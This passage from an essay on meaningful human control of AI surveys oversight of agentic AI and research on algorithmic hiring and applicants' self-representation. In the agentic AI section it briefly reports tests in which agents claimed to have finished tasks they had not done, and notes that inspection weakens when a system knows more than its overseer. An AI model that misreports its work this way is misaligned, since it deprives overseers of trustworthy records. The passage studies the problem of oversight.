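The sample was small and came from a university community, so some of the links the study did not find may exist. Still, it is good evidence that questionnaires alone cannot establish whether a driver has meaningful control, as its authors accepted. One reply to the objection is that a test can be useful without producing a score, which is how *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Suryana and colleagues. They applied tracking and tracing to interviews with 103 Tesla users. The method located failures, including gaps between what users expected and what the cars did, but did not measure compliance. Such findings can help a designer improve a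 car but are much less helpful to a regulator who has to approve one, although George and colleagues hoped that experiments like theirs could eventually serve as evidence for approval.

### When reasons do not settle the choice

The AiTech group held that a system must have all four properties, at least to some degree, to be under meaningful human control, but that having them might not be enough. Such control also does not prevent people from deliberately building something unethical, so the group treated the protection of human rights as a separate aim.

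Kozlovski found a problem with the idea of tracking itself. Sometimes the relevant reasons don't show which option is best. Someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better, yet the two are not exactly equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the matter, but often it doesn't. An employer can face the same difficulty with two good applicants. The moral domain excludes unacceptable reasons but does not rank the acceptable ones. Kozlovski argued that this affects tracing too, which is plausible because a list of each applicant's merits would not explain why the software preferred one of them.

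Tracking only good reasons doesn't solve the problem. Herman Veluwenkamp, one of the thirteen AiTech authors, argued in 2022 that systems should track reasons that really count in favour of an action, not whatever motivates the user. Kozlovski replied that good reasons often fail to settle a choice. Veluwenkamp's proposal could also make a car refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino, and it is far from clear that it should.

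Philosophers have suggested two ways to choose in such cases. One is to define the standard more precisely, for example by specifying what "best applicant" means for this job. The other, from Ruth Chang, is for a person to commit to one option and so create a reason for it. Kozlovski left it to future research to fit either into the framework. A partial answer, based on the AiTech properties, would be to make the software flag such cases and pass them to someone with the ability and authority to choose. The software would have to recognise these cases, and even then a busy manager might simply take the first name on the list.

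### Fast and highly capable systems

The AiTech group wanted people to be able to influence a system throughout its operation. That is hard with AI agents, which plan and carry out long series of actions by themselves. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence at dozens of items an hour. The agent would be of little use if the leader had to approve every action. But actions that each look reasonable can form a bad pattern. Over a week, the agent might have a good reason for every meeting it declines and still turn away mostly students, because they tend to ask at short notice. By the time the leader notices, the students have already missed their supervision.

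The authors' answer is to do more of the work of control before the agent starts. The leader writes what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content:

- the purposes of the agent's work, and which of them take priority
- what the agent may and may not do
- the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules do not decide a case
- the conditions under which it must stop and ask a person

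Afterwards the leader inspects the record of the agent's actions, looks for patterns, and revises the agenda. In the example, the leader might discover that supervising students deserves more weight than it had in the agenda. This resembles the moral domain of the AiTech paper, with a routine for correcting it. It also builds on the 2018 account, in which control need not be close in time to the action. The leader must answer for the agenda even without having foreseen a particular mistake or being at fault, but having to give an explanation is not the same as deserving blame.

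The proposal depends on records that a person can read and trust. Baum and colleagues themselves cited tests in which agents reported completing a task that they had not completed. Inspection is also weaker when the system knows more than the inspector. The simulator study did not address this situation, because its drivers could always see a danger that the automation missed. George and colleagues left the opposite case to future work.

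Baum and colleagues concluded that people should postpone using high-risk agents until they can write an adequate agenda, inspect the results and make corrections take effect. Aizenberg and van den Hoven took a similar view, that designers should reject AI where no design meets the requirements. It is less clear whether the law would also forbid using high-risk agents without such control. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in proportion to their risks, autonomy and context, so Baum and colleagues thought the answer would depend on the case.

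## Hiring algorithms and how job seekers represent themselves, 2022 onward

Hiring, one of several examples in Aizenberg's earlier papers, then became the main subject. In 2022, Dennis and Aizenberg introduced *Ethics of AI in Human Resources*, a collection of five articles. To explain why employers like hiring software, they cited Unilever's head of human resources, who credited the company's automated screening with saving about 70,000 hours of interviewing and assessing candidates. They also asked whether the products work, and pointed out that even those that do can discriminate, invade privacy or restrict people's autonomy. The 2023 paper is about a less familiar issue named in the collection's description, which is whether applicants can still control how they communicate their skills, motivation and experience.

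### The case against scoring teamwork

Aizenberg, Dennis and van den Hoven (2023), in *Examining the assumptions of AI hiring assessments*, began with how the software produces knowledge about a person. It presents a stimulus, such as an interview question or a game, measures the response, and converts the measurement into a score for an attribute such as willingness to learn. Traditional psychological tests work in the same way, with different stimuli and measurements. Both therefore depend on the psychometric paradigm, which makes four assumptions:

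- A person's attribute is stable across time and contexts.
- The attribute has a true value, called the true score.
- Differences between measurements of the same person are error.
- A numerical scale can represent the attribute meaningfully.

The basic model of test theory puts this in one line:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the idealised average a person would get under all acceptable test conditions. If someone scores 6 on Monday and 8 on Thursday, in the model both results are imperfect readings of a single level of ability.

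It is reasonable to assume that an applicant has one true level of physical strength. A test can compare what the applicant lifts with what the job requires, and small differences over a short period can be treated as error. This assumption fits teamwork less well. A person might support a team in a hospital by quietly covering for colleagues, and in a design studio by objecting to a weak idea. Aizenberg and colleagues argued that the meaning of such an attribute depends on the setting and on how the people in it understand each other. On this view, the attribute has no single true value, and the variation that a test discards as error is information about what the person could contribute.

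Aizenberg and his co-authors drew conclusions about the validity of hiring scores and about applicants' dignity in Halbertal's sense. On validity, a teamwork score fixes a single meaning of teamwork that neither the applicant nor the employer can negotiate. In practice, teamwork becomes whatever the test measures, and the employer may lose the information it wanted. On dignity, applicants can still choose what to reveal, but because they cannot discuss the score, they lose the other part of autonomy over self-representation, which is negotiating how the employer sees them.

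The paper is a conceptual analysis based on earlier literature, with no experiment or data from applicants. Whether teamwork lacks a stable component is partly an empirical question. People who cooperate well in one job may tend to do so in the next, in which case a score could measure something real even if it missed a great deal. An employer could also narrow the attribute to a specific behavior, such as whether a nurse passes on every relevant detail at a change of shift. Aizenberg and colleagues allowed for such cases by accepting measurement as an option where a study of the job shows that the attribute fits the four assumptions.

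### Paul and Michelle

The authors illustrated the argument with an imagined job seeker, Paul, and an employer, Michelle. In a face-to-face interview, Michelle asks Paul for his vision of healthy and productive teamwork. Paul describes how several members of his team fell ill during the COVID-19 pandemic and the others filled in for them through a few tense months. If Michelle takes this as a story about poor planning, Paul can notice and explain what the experience taught him. They may never understand each other perfectly, but Paul represents himself and has a chance to correct her.

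In the AI version, Paul records the same story for software like that in the AiTech group's example. Michelle receives scores for teamwork, willingness to learn and conscientiousness, while Paul cannot tell how the software interprets his answers. Michelle will hear the story only if she opens the recording, which she is unlikely to do unless his scores put him near the top. She may judge Paul by his scores and not by what he says he can do or plans to do. The paper calls this danger data determinism, a term that Edith Ramirez, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had used in 2013. A strength that nobody in the training data had may also add nothing to his scores.

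The comparison is schematic, as the authors acknowledged, and it favours their side. It sets an attentive interviewer against crude software.

### Human bias and large applicant pools

Aizenberg and colleagues acknowledged that human interviewers also reduce people to labels. They argued that a conversation protects applicants only if the employer supports it with suitable procedures, policies and training.

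*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that shows why that support matters. The researchers advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool each scored 1,019 completed interviews. The recruiters tended to score later answers much like the first one, and their scores varied with the time of day. The tool's scores did not change over the day, and the share of women on its shortlists was over 10 percentage points higher than on the recruiters' shortlists. Almost all the interviews were one-way recordings in which the recruiters could not ask applicants what they meant, so the experiment provides evidence against human scoring but little evidence about conversation between recruiters and applicants.

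Aizenberg and colleagues conceded that their conversation-based approach would probably require more time and money from employers, especially where many people apply, and that some limits on applicants' autonomy are likely. They wanted a strong justification for every limit, but still held that using fixed scores for attributes like teamwork is scientifically and morally unacceptable. They left the wider conflict between applicants' needs and employers' resources to be settled through politics.

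This does not help an employer with 5,000 applicants, who could not talk to them all anyway. Without a scored interview, a recruiter would often just look at each CV for a few seconds, which gives Paul no chance to tell his story either. But one-way interviews also deter some applicants. Avery and colleagues randomly assigned applicants to a one-way interview, a live online interview or no interview. Compared with no interview, the one-way interview reduced the share who continued with their application by about 53% and the live one by 20%, although only 94 people were in the live group. In a separate experiment with more than 600 people, the researchers traced this reluctance to beliefs that one-way interviews mean more competition and are less fair.

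### Prediction without meaning

An employer might answer that a teamwork score doesn't have to capture what teamwork means as long as it predicts who will do the job well. Organisational psychologists distinguish between whether a test measures the attribute it is named after and whether its scores predict job performance, so a teamwork test could be useful even if it measures something else.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, cite a 1994 meta-analysis by Michael McDaniel and colleagues as evidence that interviewers are worse at detecting talent in unstructured interviews than in structured ones. Michelle might therefore understand Paul better in an open conversation but predict his performance less accurately. But Aizenberg and colleagues reported that organisational psychologists have also complained about how little evidence there is for the newer AI tools. A 2022 audit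 by Rhea and colleagues found two personality-scoring tools too unreliable to count as valid.

The economists Avery and colleagues got a more favourable result. They looked up applicants' careers on LinkedIn a year later and found that the AI tool's interview scores were generally at least twice as predictive of employment and seniority as the recruiters' scores or measures based on CVs. However, employment and seniority do not directly measure how well people do their jobs. Most Fortune 100 companies use this tool, so its scores may have predicted these outcomes partly because other employers select people in a similar way.

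A score that did predict job performance would seriously weaken the paper's claim about validity. The objection about dignity would remain, because Michelle would still be judging Paul by a prediction he could not discuss with her. But the validity claim would no longer support that objection, and an applicant who cares more about getting the job than about being understood may not share it.

### Asking job seekers

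Aizenberg and colleagues wanted employers to consider four questions before deciding to use an algorithm:

- Which meanings of an attribute can this kind of assessment discover, and which does it miss?
- What other kinds of assessment are there?
- What are the ethical implications of choosing one kind over another?
- Which practical methods are compatible with the preferred kind?

Employers would answer these questions together with job seekers, recruiters, designers and others, starting with what an attribute such as teamwork involves in the job. This can reveal disagreements among people who assumed they agreed.

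Students at TU Delft had already begun working with job seekers on self-representation. In *Empowering Academic Graduate Job Search*, Ter Haar Romenij (2020) designed a website to match graduates with vacancies by tasks, using a vocabulary that job seekers helped to develop. Aizenberg advised on the project, which produced an interface design but not a working service. TU Delft's *Empowering job seekers with effective self-representation* presents the project as a practical example of the human rights approach. Aizenberg also mentored Ahn (2022), who used interviews and a creative session with job seekers to design an interactive online CV in *Enabling job seekers' self-representation in job application*. He also mentored a conceptual bachelor's thesis, Kedem (2021), *How Can Socio-Technical Systems Design Approaches Ensure Autonomy in Hiring Practices?*

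The project closest to the 2023 argument is van der Ploeg's master's thesis, *The Meaning in Hiring* (2021), in which van der Ploeg thanks Aizenberg as one of the supervisors. Seven students and recent graduates recorded answers for a simulated AI interviewer. The next day they received reports that van der Ploeg had deliberately distorted, with misquoted answers, an unexplained percentage score and a meaningless personality profile. Participants disliked being unable to ask questions or steer the conversation, and five of the seven said it was hard to convey their meaning and values. The reports made most of them sad or angry. Because van der Ploeg designed the reports to provoke, these reactions are evidence of what applicants care about but don't show how accurately real software represents them.

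Van der Ploeg then tested a remedy in which three participants, two of them from the earlier test, read a transcript of their answers with an interpretation of each and could correct both. They welcomed the control but felt the text lost much of what they had expressed in speech. The remedy also relies on applicants noticing when software misrepresents them, which they may not always do. One participant in the earlier test had partly recognised herself in a deliberately nonsensical report. The thesis recommends feedback during the interview, clearer expectations and a way for applicants to escalate problems.

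### AI interviewers that hold a conversation

In the 2023 example, the software cannot interpret Paul's story or ask about it. Language models have made this limitation out of date. In *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), an experiment with simulated job interviews, the interviewer took turns with the applicant and allowed clarifications in real time.

Jabarian and Henkel tested an AI voice agent that interviewed real applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The recruitment firm that supplied the data received 70,884 applications. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the researchers randomised 67,056 eligible ones, and the main comparison covers 53,660. Some applicants spoke to a human recruiter, some to the AI agent, and some could choose. The agent told applicants it was an AI, followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and asked follow-up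 questions. A human recruiter then reviewed every interview and the applicant's results on a language and analytical test before making the decision.

Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a recruiter, a relative increase of 12%. Those assigned to the AI were also 17% more likely to be hired and still employed after a month. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly overall, though the AI felt less natural. Reports of gender discrimination fell from 5.98% to 3.30% with the AI, and 78% of applicants given a choice chose it. However, 5% ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7%. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm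 after the study.

This is strong evidence that software can conduct a structured interview for this kind of job without making applicants worse off on average. It doesn't support the scoring that Aizenberg and colleagues criticised, because people made all the decisions. Applicants also asked fewer questions when they spoke to the AI, and recruiters who reviewed the AI interviews afterwards couldn't ask applicants to explain unclear answers.

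Other systems put more software between applicants and employers. In *Better Together* (2025), an AI interviewer asks follow-up questions and then writes a report on the applicant's skills for the recruiter. In one experiment, 1,108 of 4,323 invited applicants completed the interview. With such a system, Paul could explain what the pandemic taught him about teamwork, but Michelle would read the software's account of it. Conversational AI therefore weakens the premise that applicants cannot clarify what they mean. They still cannot negotiate that meaning with the employer unless the employer reads the conversation and can reply, or at least lets applicants correct the report.

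### How people adapt to AI assessment

Applicants also present themselves differently when they expect an AI to assess them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) examined this in 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In a pilot on the freelancing platform Upwork, the researchers advertised an event-planning job in two versions, one saying that an AI would assess applicants and the other that a human would. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The average was 4.41 for the AI version and 4.02 for the human one, although the researchers could not guarantee that applicants were randomly assigned.

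A controlled study of 513 people, who imagined applying to a college, had a similar result. Those who expected an AI assessor rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82), apparently because they believed that AI prioritizes analytical qualities. In another study, people who expected an AI assessor also described themselves as more analytical than people who expected no assessment.

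These differences are modest, and several of the studies used imagined applications. They lend some support to the worry about self-representation, since people changed how they described themselves based on a guess about the software. But applicants also try to please human interviewers, and deciding which side of yourself to show is part of the autonomy that Aizenberg and colleagues defended. The harm is clearer if the guess is wrong, because someone applying for a job in care might play down the qualities the employer is looking for.

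Recruiters adapt to hiring algorithms too, which matters because a common safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person. In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Brookings Institution, 2025), Wilson and Caliskan asked over 500 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, some with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, participants chose mostly white candidates 49.3% of the time. When the AI favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, they did so 90.4% of the time. When it went against the stereotype and favoured non-white candidates, participants chose mostly non-white candidates 90.7% of the time.

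Wilson and Caliskan's title refers to the autonomy of decision-makers, not job seekers, and the participants were judging CVs. Even so, the result suggests that Michelle's freedom to overrule Paul's score may help him little if she rarely uses it.

### Dutch supervision and the EU AI Act

The Dutch Data Protection Authority has similar concerns about what applicants can see and dispute. In its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (February 2026), it warned that recruitment often lacks adequate explanations and transparency. Employers use game-based tests to filter candidates, but outsiders cannot tell how some of these tests could accurately predict suitability for a job. In one online assessment, the employer saw more detailed results than the candidate did. The authority considered this hard to reconcile with the right to an explanation, because candidates can hardly defend themselves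 against results they have not seen. It also found little public information about which organisations use which systems. There is no evidence that Aizenberg worked on the report.

According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the EU's AI Act presents providers of recruitment systems with three challenges. They must be able to establish that a system helps select the most suitable candidate and how it does so, ensure that it does not discriminate, and be able to explain to candidates how it assessed them. Paul would learn more from such an explanation than he does in the 2023 example, but it would not by itself let him discuss with Michelle what teamwork means.

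These requirements, postponed in July 2026, are due to apply from 2 December 2027. The EU's general data protection law already applies to such systems.
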